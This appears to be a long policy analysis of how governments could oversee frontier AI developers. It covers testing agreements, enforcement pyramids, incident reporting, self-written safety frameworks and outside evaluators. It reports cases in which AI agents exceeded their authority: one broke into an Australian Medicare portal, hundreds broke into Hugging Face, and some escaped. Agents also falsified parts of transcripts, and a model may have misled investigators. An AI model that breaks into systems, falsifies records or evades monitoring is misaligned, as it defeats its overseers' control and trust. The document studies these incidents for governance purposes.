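The US centre made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In May 2026 its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), these cover research as well as tests before and after release. Developers may supply versions of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Officials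 can use these versions to find out what the model can do, since tests of the public version mostly measure how well it refuses.

An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Agencies use classified tests to decide which models it covers, then ask the developer for access for up to 30 days before the first outside companies get the model. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't take money from developers, assess the tests independently. The White House said in August that it had finalised the scheme, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing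 framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not release the document, the measures or a starting date.

A developer can refuse to sign a testing agreement, withhold a particular model, keep the safeguards on during testing, or ignore what the testers find. The state can withhold its classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, which a developer can't easily get elsewhere, and can buy from a rival instead. It can also renegotiate the terms, as the US centre did with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*). But the agreements give neither testing body the power to stop a release.

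In Scholz's pollution game, this would be an agency that can only cooperate. Since the agency never retaliates, complying is never a firm's best choice, however much it values future payoffs. Developers must therefore have other reasons to take part. They get free expert testing, and they may hope to head off stricter laws. Ayres and Braithwaite expected the threat of regulation to discipline a whole industry in this second way.

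Britain has had a small test of this. In August 2025, sixty parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a public commitment by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing details of its safety tests at the time. That December, the government signed a wider partnership with the company. Ministers may have thought the lapse too minor to matter, but the company faced no visible penalty for it.

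### Whether a state would notice

Tit-for-tat also requires the agency to notice cheating often enough, which is the condition on q in the earlier calculations. Events in Australia suggest that governments can't yet do this without the developers' help.

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

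| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
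| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it was searching the records of billions of earlier test and training runs. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to understand the facts, and that waiting was a mistake. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

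In this case, q is the chance that the developer notices what its agent has done, multiplied by the chance that it then tells the government. Suppose a developer notices 80 per cent of such breaches and reports 70 per cent of those. The government learns of 56 per cent, which is only just enough for a forgiving agency facing a firm with a discount factor of 0.9. These percentages are invented, and nobody outside the companies can estimate the real ones. The companies may struggle to do so too. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing and that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

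The firm in Scholz's model also chooses to cheat, whereas OpenAI did not instruct its agent to break into the portal. But OpenAI did choose how closely to monitor the agent and when to report the breach, so those are the decisions a government can usefully reward or punish.

To encourage reporting, a government has to treat a firm that reports its own breaches much better than one that hides them. If outsiders would discover only one in twenty hidden breaches, the penalty for hiding a breach has to be more than twenty times the penalty for reporting it, or a firm that cares only about money will not report. The US aviation regulator could get reports from airlines because it had penalties it could waive in return.

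By contrast, American agencies asked AI developers in October 2026 to voluntarily share details of control failures and near-misses, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. An offer of leniency gives developers little reason to report if they face no penalty for staying silent. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

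The Medicare documents also show a risk of closeness. Once officials knew of the breach, the minister's staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before the government was ready. The agency's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. He had legitimate reasons to keep a weakness quiet while his team was still checking it. But an agency embarrassed by a breach and a company embarrassed by its agent both gain from silence, so they can agree on it without any lobbying.

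### Whether a race shortens the horizon

Tit-for-tat works only if a firm cares enough about later rounds to forgo the gains from cheating now. A race between AI developers could undermine this condition in two ways. It increases those gains, because a few months' lead may win customers, staff and investors. It may also convince a developer that its current relationship with the regulator won't last, either because the winner will be too important to punish or because the technology will have changed everything by then.

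In the example from earlier sections, tit-for-tat needed a discount factor of at least 0.75. If a race raises the reward for cheating from 10 to 13, the threshold rises to 0.86. If a developer values next year's dollar at 95 cents and sees a 30 per cent chance each year that the relationship will end, its yearly discount factor is about 0.67, far below the 0.86 needed.

But this calculation assumes that the agency takes a year to respond. If it responds within three months, the discount factor for a round is about 0.90, and complying is again the better strategy for the developer. The break-even response time in this example is about four and a half months. An agency can therefore encourage compliance by responding faster, even though it can't make the race less intense.

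The European Commission's response to the summer's incidents has been slower than this. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents in October and sent more questions in November. Bloomberg reported in early December that formal proceedings would follow that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). This pace is quick for a competition or privacy case, but a developer may release several models in that time.

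The government's side of the relationship may be even less stable. The US centre hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute has run the centre since. A developer that has built a good record with one director can't be sure that the next will take it into account.

There are also reasons to expect developers to be patient. They are few, they intend to stay in business, and they need governments for electricity, contracts and protection against foreign spies. Firms that expect governments to matter more as AI improves should care more about their reputation with them. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question that can't be settled by public statements, because an impatient firm would also claim to be patient.

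### When the first cheat is too costly

Tit-for-tat lets a dishonest firm cheat once. In the earlier comparison on Scholz's numbers, at a discount factor of 0.9, starting gently gained 200 tons from each firm that reciprocated and lost 25 tons to each that always evaded. If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that a developer always evades, starting gently is still better unless the first cheat does about 800 times as much harm as the 25 tons in the pollution game. Most breaches of business law would do far less harm than that, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon might do more.

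The Medicare breach was a tolerable first cheat. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called its impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*), and investigators found no sign that the agent had read patient records. So the government could learn from it and start considering tougher rules. But each generation of models is more capable than the last, and a government that waits for a first cheat can't be sure the harm will be minor.

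Braithwaite treats starting at the base of the pyramid as only a presumption, so an agency can start higher for grave risks if it can identify them in advance. For AI, a model's capability is a workable way to identify them, because a government can test for it before anything goes wrong.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, already places extra duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. The duties apply to every developer of such a model, however well it has behaved, so a firm has less reason to take them as an accusation. The regulator can then be tougher or gentler with a firm depending on its conduct.

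The weak point is timing, because the European duties mainly concern models on the market, while the agents that broke into other organisations in 2026 were still being tested. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases, as *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Act doesn't apply during testing, but does once a model escapes and affects the European market. If the official is right, the Commission can act only after an escape, when the first cheat has already happened. To start higher up the pyramid, a government would need powers over how developers train and test their most capable models.

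### The rungs that exist

No single government has a complete pyramid for frontier AI, but several have parts of one:

| Rung | What it involves | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies endorse internal controls and audits | Signed in September; not enforceable |
| Testing agreements | Officials test models with the developer's consent | In use in Britain and the United States |
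| EU information requests | Developers answer questions about safety and incidents | In use since August |
| EU formal proceedings | The Commission investigates a suspected breach | Planned for December or January |
| State fines | Up to $1m per violation in California; up to $1m in New York, then $3m for repeat violations | In force in California; New York's start on 1 January 2027 |
| EU fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Available since 2 August |
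| EU market restrictions | The Commission limits or withdraws a model | Available since 2 August |

The accord is the gentlest of these. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investment, who negotiated binding agreements with companies, points out that the one-page text says the companies "believe" they "should" adopt controls. He says a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The only thing the companies say they *will* do is meet regularly.

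The EU has the nearest thing to a working pyramid, and so far it has climbed it in the order Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for these models, then gained the power to inspect models, restrict them and impose fines (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later it sent its first "simple" requests for information. The Commission can also demand information by formal decision, which is a step up (Hardwareluxx, *Hugging-Face-Hack*). Virkkunen has said that requests always come first and investigations may follow. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could raise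 q without relying on developers to report themselves.

The fines may be too small to deter firms racing to develop frontier AI. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about eleven days' revenue, so a firm that cares only about money would rather pay the fine than accept a safeguard that costs twelve days' revenue. The law bases the fine on the previous year's turnover, so if a company's sales have since tripled, the fine is worth less than four days of current revenue. A company with $20bn in annual revenue would earn New York's maximum fine of $3m in less than an hour and a half. Unless these fines damage a firm's reputation or come with an order to change its conduct, the firm can treat them as a business expense rather than a reason to comply.

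New York's RAISE Act may matter more for the information it requires than for its fines. The largest developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it. A deadline gives an agency something definite to enforce, though the 72 hours start only once the developer knows or should reasonably suspect that an incident has happened.

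### Whether a state would use the tip

A threat to take a company's models off the market works only if the company believes it. The largest developers may become like a utility whose licence no regulator could revoke, because businesses and public services increasingly build on a few developers' models, and withdrawing one would hurt many people who had done nothing wrong.

Governments also see developers as strategic assets. The United States treats its lead over China in AI as a national priority, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The EU, by contrast, would mostly be punishing American developers. Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could raise tensions with Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies. A developer may reasonably guess that a European commissioner would have to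 consider the risk of a trade war before banning it from the market.

But governments have used severe measures against these companies. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored it about a month later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. This is almost a textbook example of escalation and forgiveness. The suspension also did little harm to either side, since ChatGPT was four months old and few Italians depended on it.

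In early 2026, the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The dispute shows that being a strategic asset doesn't protect a developer from its government. But the government was punishing Anthropic for restricting the use of its models, so other developers might conclude that they have more to fear from refusing the state's demands than from weakening their own safeguards.

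The tip of the enforcement pyramid will probably remain available for small or foreign developers but become less credible against the most important domestic ones. Narrower sanctions would help, because an agency could ban one risky function, delay a single release or halt a particular type of test without depriving existing customers of a service they rely on.

### Firms that write their own rules

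Developers write most of the detailed rules on frontier AI. Their safety frameworks set out which capabilities they will test for and which safeguards they will apply if a model has them. For example, a model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon might need stronger protection against theft and misuse before release.

This resembles the first half of enforced self-regulation, which Ayres and Braithwaite proposed as a middle way between trusting an industry and writing detailed rules for it. Each firm drafts rules for its own circumstances, and public-interest groups can comment on them. The agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak by the legislature's minimum standards. The firm pays for its own compliance staff, and the agency checks that they are independent and do their job. Breaking an approved rule is an offence, even though the firm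 wrote it.

By 1992, American law already held some companies to their own plans and specifications. Coal mines wrote their own roof-support plans, and an official at the Vanhoose Coal Company went to prison for 60 days after the company ignored its approved plan and a miner died. A court upheld a penalty against Chrysler for departing from the specifications in its emissions certificate, although the company said its cars still met the federal limits.

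#### Why the idea suits AI

Ayres and Braithwaite's arguments for the scheme fit frontier AI well. They thought detailed state rules would freeze technology as it stood when the rules were written, and in AI a rule can be out of date within months. A firm can revise its own rules as soon as it discovers a new danger, while the state is still consulting others.

Insiders can also run checks that outsiders can't. A quality manager at a drug company secretly put weak samples into a production run to see whether his laboratory would notice. An AI developer could similarly test its monitoring by planting an agent that misbehaves on purpose.

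The objection that an agency would be overwhelmed by thousands of rulebooks hardly applies to frontier AI, which has few leading firms. Officials needed only a couple of days to approve most mine plans, and up to 30 days for unusual ones. AI frameworks would take longer because they deal with less familiar risks, but an agency might have to read only ten.

Other weaknesses are more serious for frontier AI. Firms will write rules with loopholes, and Ayres and Braithwaite admitted they had no satisfactory answer, except that firms also find loopholes in rules written by the state. An agency with fewer experts than the developer is poorly placed to spot these loopholes. Compliance staff may also give in to their employers. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted compliance directors to report to the chief executive or the board, not to the managers whose work they check, and to face criminal charges if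 they failed to tell the agency that managers had overruled them. In 2024, Anthropic put Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, in charge of overseeing its framework. He had the authority to be heard, but he also helped lead the work he was meant to check.

#### What the firm can change alone

The main difference between the proposal and current practice is who controls the rule after the firm has written it:

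| | Enforced self-regulation | Developer's voluntary framework | Framework under California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The agency | The developer | The developer |
| Can the firm weaken it alone? | No | Yes | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons |
| Penalty for breaking it | Prosecution or fines | None in law | Up to $1m per violation |
| If managers overrule compliance staff | Staff must tell the agency | The firm decides who hears | The law protects staff who report serious dangers |

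California's law, in force since January 2026, comes closer to enforced self-regulation than the voluntary frameworks do, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own rules. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, goes a little further by requiring developers to send their frameworks to the AI Office. But neither requires developers to get official approval before their frameworks take effect.

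The first version of Anthropic's framework, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version without this pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI had already said in its framework in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

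A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the world may end up with equally dangerous models from less careful companies. Anthropic also announced the new policy openly. The public would have been worse informed if the company had left in place a pledge it no longer intended to honour.

The argument is a good reason to give someone other than the company control of the rule. A pledge to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to withdraw it. An agency that had approved the rule could have refused the change, or could have removed the reason for it by imposing the same requirement on Anthropic's competitors, which a company can't do.

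Ayres and Braithwaite wanted mines to write their own roof plans, but they thought the limit on coal dust should be national and non-negotiable because the danger of cosy local deals was too great. For AI, developers could decide how to test and secure a model, while the law set the level of danger at which they must stop. A national limit would weaken the race argument but not eliminate it, because foreign rivals could still continue.

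### Evidence of capture in AI policy

The 2024 study *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Kevin Wei and three colleagues, was an early attempt to find out how capture might work in American AI policy. They interviewed 17 policy experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. The experts most often mentioned these channels of influence:

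| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Only some of these channels resemble the lobbying in Ayres and Braithwaite's model of capture. A company that decides which risks people discuss can get the rules it wants even from officials who have no sympathy for it. But the study records what 17 people believed in the early days of AI policy, so it can't show how often the channels worked or whether policy would have been different without them.

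In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, examined how the EU wrote its AI code of practice and concluded that the industry had weakened it. Model developers had their own workshops with the experts who drafted the code, while other participants had less direct access. But the drafters may have given developers this access because they needed to know what developers could actually do, so the access alone doesn't show that the industry weakened the code.

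Companies also spend money on elections. The political fund Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, its first target. In 2026, Anthropic gave $20m to a group that supports AI safeguards. The industry's members are funding opposing campaigns, whereas Stigler expected a compact industry to pursue a common interest. This division makes it harder for the industry as a whole to capture policy, although one company could still benefit from rules that suit it better than its rivals.

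In the most recent evidence, from the US centre, politicians seem to threaten its independence more than friendships between testers and developers do. In October 2026, CNA relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News published an Associated Press report that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*AP sources*, 2026). Critics quoted in the report feared that officials would alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

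The centre had also stopped publishing its safety reports on some AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that only wanted a weak examiner would do the opposite, though a company might also prefer a friendly federal tester to fifty state regulators.

In Britain, the risk comes from a conflict of roles. The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also makes agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to use their models in public services and encourage investment. The US Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict because it both regulated oil companies and collected revenue from them. The institute's staff may test models independently, but the ministers who decide what to do with the results have other reasons to stay on good terms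 with the companies.

None of this proves that developers have captured either body. The test from the Southwest Airlines case is whether an agency still acts against a firm it knows is cheating, so it can't be applied to a body with no power to punish. The EU's AI Office will be the first body the test applies to, because it can punish companies and has asked them what happened. If the Office concludes that a developer broke the Act and does nothing, that will be better evidence of capture than frequent meetings.

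## Secrecy, expertise and outside groups in frontier AI oversight

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a public-interest group to have the regulator's information, a seat in negotiations and the right to enforce the law. No outside group has all three for any frontier AI developer. A few have had some of that information, on terms that the developers largely set.

### What outsiders could see

A regulator can reasonably show every member of a group its files on a dangerous machine, because those files are of little use to a criminal. But some of the information an AI developer holds would be very useful to one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety information private. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

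These reasons justify different restrictions. If information could help an attacker, only people whom someone has vetted should see it. If it could help a rival company, an evaluator can promise not to pass it on, as auditors and patent lawyers do. Much of what developers hold falls under one reason more than the other:

| What the developer holds | Security reason for secrecy | Commercial reason for secrecy | Who outside could see it |
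|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Strong, since a thief could run the model without safeguards | Strong | Nobody needs a copy, because evaluators can test the model on the company's computers |
| Security details | Strong until the company fixes the weakness | Weak | Vetted experts at once, others after the fix |
| Dangerous-capability results | Strong for the methods, weak for the overall finding | Moderate | Vetted experts in full, the public in summary |
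| Incident reports | Usually short-lived | Mostly embarrassment | Anyone, after the fix |
| Safety arguments (the developer's case that a model is safe enough) | Weak, except for details that would help someone evade monitoring | Moderate | The public, with some redactions |
| Model design and training methods | Moderate, since a hostile state could copy them | Strong | Evaluators bound to confidentiality |

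The last row is the most difficult. Some model designs could let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read, which would make it harder to monitor. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, disputes between evaluators and companies often arise because the same information is both valuable intellectual property and evidence about risk.

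Under California's law, a developer can leave trade secrets and security details out of its published safety framework, but must describe and justify what it omits. There is less reason to keep incident reports secret, yet they go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public-records requests. The office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. An outside group can therefore read a developer's promises but not the reports that might show it broke them. By contrast, anyone can read the discharge reports of American water polluters.

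Secrecy also weakens contestable guardianship, because nobody else can tell whether six people bound by a confidentiality agreement judged the evidence honestly. If a second vetted group checked the same evidence, that would restore some of the pressure on the first to be honest, though far less than opening the files to thousands of union members would.

### Who would take the seat

Factory workers can elect someone to talk to the inspector, but a dangerous AI model puts almost everyone at risk, and Mancur Olson's theory predicts that so large a group will organise badly. Even so, Ayres and Braithwaite's assumption that some group will have pushed for a regulatory law holds in California, where the advocacy group Encode co-sponsored the state's frontier AI law. Groups like this could speak for the public in negotiations, but they would struggle to judge a developer's technical evidence.

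Campaign groups would also struggle to pay for the work. In July and August 2026, three researchers used computing worth about $400,000 in six days to investigate a single incident at OpenAI, according to an estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI provided the computing free. Few campaign groups could have afforded it, and one that accepted it free would have depended on the company it was investigating.

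There are four plausible candidates for the seat:

| Candidate | Inside information | Technical skill | Freedom to challenge the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Whatever the developer allows | High | Limited by the need for future access |
| Employees | High | High | Low without strong protection |
| Civil-society groups | Only what is public | Often low | High |
| Publicly funded experts with security clearance | Whatever the law or an agreement provides | High if the pay attracts them | Depends on the government |

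The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that tests frontier models. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have provided access and computing, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Its published list of evaluations shows how much it depends on that access. The evaluations marked as having no company involvement are of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose weights anyone can download. METR evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with those companies.

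METR's staff are also close to the people they assess. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges, a critic who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Grabosky and Braithwaite worried about this closeness in the agency, and it now appears in the third party as well. The ties don't show that METR has softened a finding.

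A single seat may therefore not be enough. Evaluators could examine the evidence, and a civil-society group could take part in the negotiations, with the right to ask the evaluators whether the developer's account is true. But the group would then have to trust the evaluators, which brings back the problem of who oversees the overseers.

### Employees as safety representatives

An employee on a developer's safety team is the nearest match to the elected safety representatives in Victoria. She works where the danger is and often knows about a problem long before any official. She also depends on the company for her income, and in Victoria that dependence kept most representatives from using their strongest powers. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped this condition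 after a journalist exposed it.

California's law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But these protections don't cover reports to outside evaluators.

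That omission mattered in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni said that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". If that is true, evaluators will hear less from staff even if the dismissals were justified.

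Money could offset some of this fear. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. At those rates, California's maximum fine of $1m per violation would yield a reward of at most $300,000, which may be much less than an employee's shares in the developer are worth. Rewards would have to come from much larger penalties to persuade many people to report.

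The European Union has extended its general whistleblower protection to breaches of the AI Act, but most of the big developers' safety staff work in the United States or Britain. None of these laws lets employees elect representatives with a right to be consulted and the power to stop dangerous work, as Victoria's law does.

### What outsiders can enforce

In California, only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the frontier AI law, and New York's law also leaves enforcement to the attorney general. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and said that its agents' breach of Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. If he had not sued, no outside group could have brought the case.

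In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework didn't require them in that case. Like environmental groups that sue water polluters, the Midas Project had compared a company's public statements with its rules. Those groups can ask a judge to decide such a dispute, but the Midas Project could only ask the attorney general to investigate.

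The EU gives outsiders slightly more power. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model that may pose a serious risk, and can ask the Commission to demand information from the model's developer. These powers come close to legal standing, but the Commission chooses the panel's members, and the panel can't seek a penalty itself.

People injured by a product can sue under ordinary law, and several families have sued OpenAI over suicides they blame on ChatGPT. These lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents. But they require a victim, so they don't help with near-misses or dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone.

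### Cleared advocates in the surveillance court

The United States already uses outsiders with security clearance in one very secret field, national security surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves this surveillance, heard only the government's side for decades. In 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance, Congress told the court's judges to name at least five people who could argue before them. The judges must appoint one of them when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless they find this inappropriate.

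The advocates see classified material and can argue for privacy, but they lost one of their first major cases. In 2015, Amy Jeffress, a former prosecutor, objected to the FBI searching foreign intelligence data for information about Americans. The judge approved the practice, though he made the FBI report some of these searches to the court.

The advocates did better in 2018, when they challenged the FBI's procedures for such searches and Judge James Boasberg ruled that parts of those procedures were unlawful. The government appealed and lost on the main point, about record-keeping, and the FBI had to change its procedures. The advocates made a technical argument in secret, against an agency with much greater resources, and succeeded because a judge had to respond to it.

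The surveillance of Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, showed the system's limits. The court approved it four times in 2016 and 2017 without appointing an advocate. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. An advocate might have asked awkward questions, but would have read the same misleading applications as the judges. Advocates also depend on the judges to appoint them, see only the material the court considers relevant, and cannot appeal on their own.

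This precedent counters the claim that nobody outside the government and an AI company can safely see dangerous information. The advocate has a judge to persuade, because the surveillance can't start or continue without the judge's approval. But no official has to approve a frontier model before its developer trains or releases it, so a cleared AI expert could read the evidence and object but would have no decision to contest.

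### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, produced a 91-page joint analysis, compared with 37 pages for OpenAI's own account (Fortune, 2026).

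OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. The questions covered which models took part, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions and how they cooperated. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent another breach.

METR had already described what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need, and The Decoder summarised the list. The investigators got about half of it:

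| What METR said investigators need | What they got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Not the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them nearly complete |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |

The first visit was to last two days. OpenAI had given the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their drafts, the investigators noted the gaps in this set, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller one. They then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that sent it. From this they estimated that the agents in their data had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

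This check matters because tripartism is weakest against misleading records. The investigators could test the company's evidence against itself, but they still relied on OpenAI's word that it had not edited the transcripts. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts as experiments, so a record could be wrong even if nobody at the company had lied.

There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, although the same model had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues admit that the model made mistakes they did not notice for some time, and they can't rule out that it deliberately misled them. They therefore could not tell whether they were wrong less often than one time in eleven, the limit in the earlier example.

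#### What they could publish

The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except for what they noted in the text.

Most of the redactions the investigators describe protected intellectual property rather than security. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. For commercial reasons, OpenAI allowed only thirty of these in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. OpenAI removed part of one agent's name for the same reasons. Readers can follow the argument, but they can't check the paraphrases against the original passages.

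Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. They stand by their conclusions, but these considerations "impacted judgment calls" when they negotiated the text, without the company having to threaten anyone.

When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates a plane crash, it relies heavily on engineers from the manufacturer and the airline, but it has a legal right to the evidence, chooses its own questions and writes its conclusions without them. An AI equivalent would still get the kind of help that OpenAI's nine researchers gave, but the company would no longer control the scope or the text.

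### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. The Hugging Face breach happened long before a release, and many risks depend on how a company monitors the models it uses internally.

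Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September and announced its arrangement with METR in October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can dispute these redactions in public, as long as it doesn't reveal what was withheld. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has narrower access and needs approval to publish.

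OpenAI followed in November with four assessors on different terms. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people there for four months. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks like contract work.

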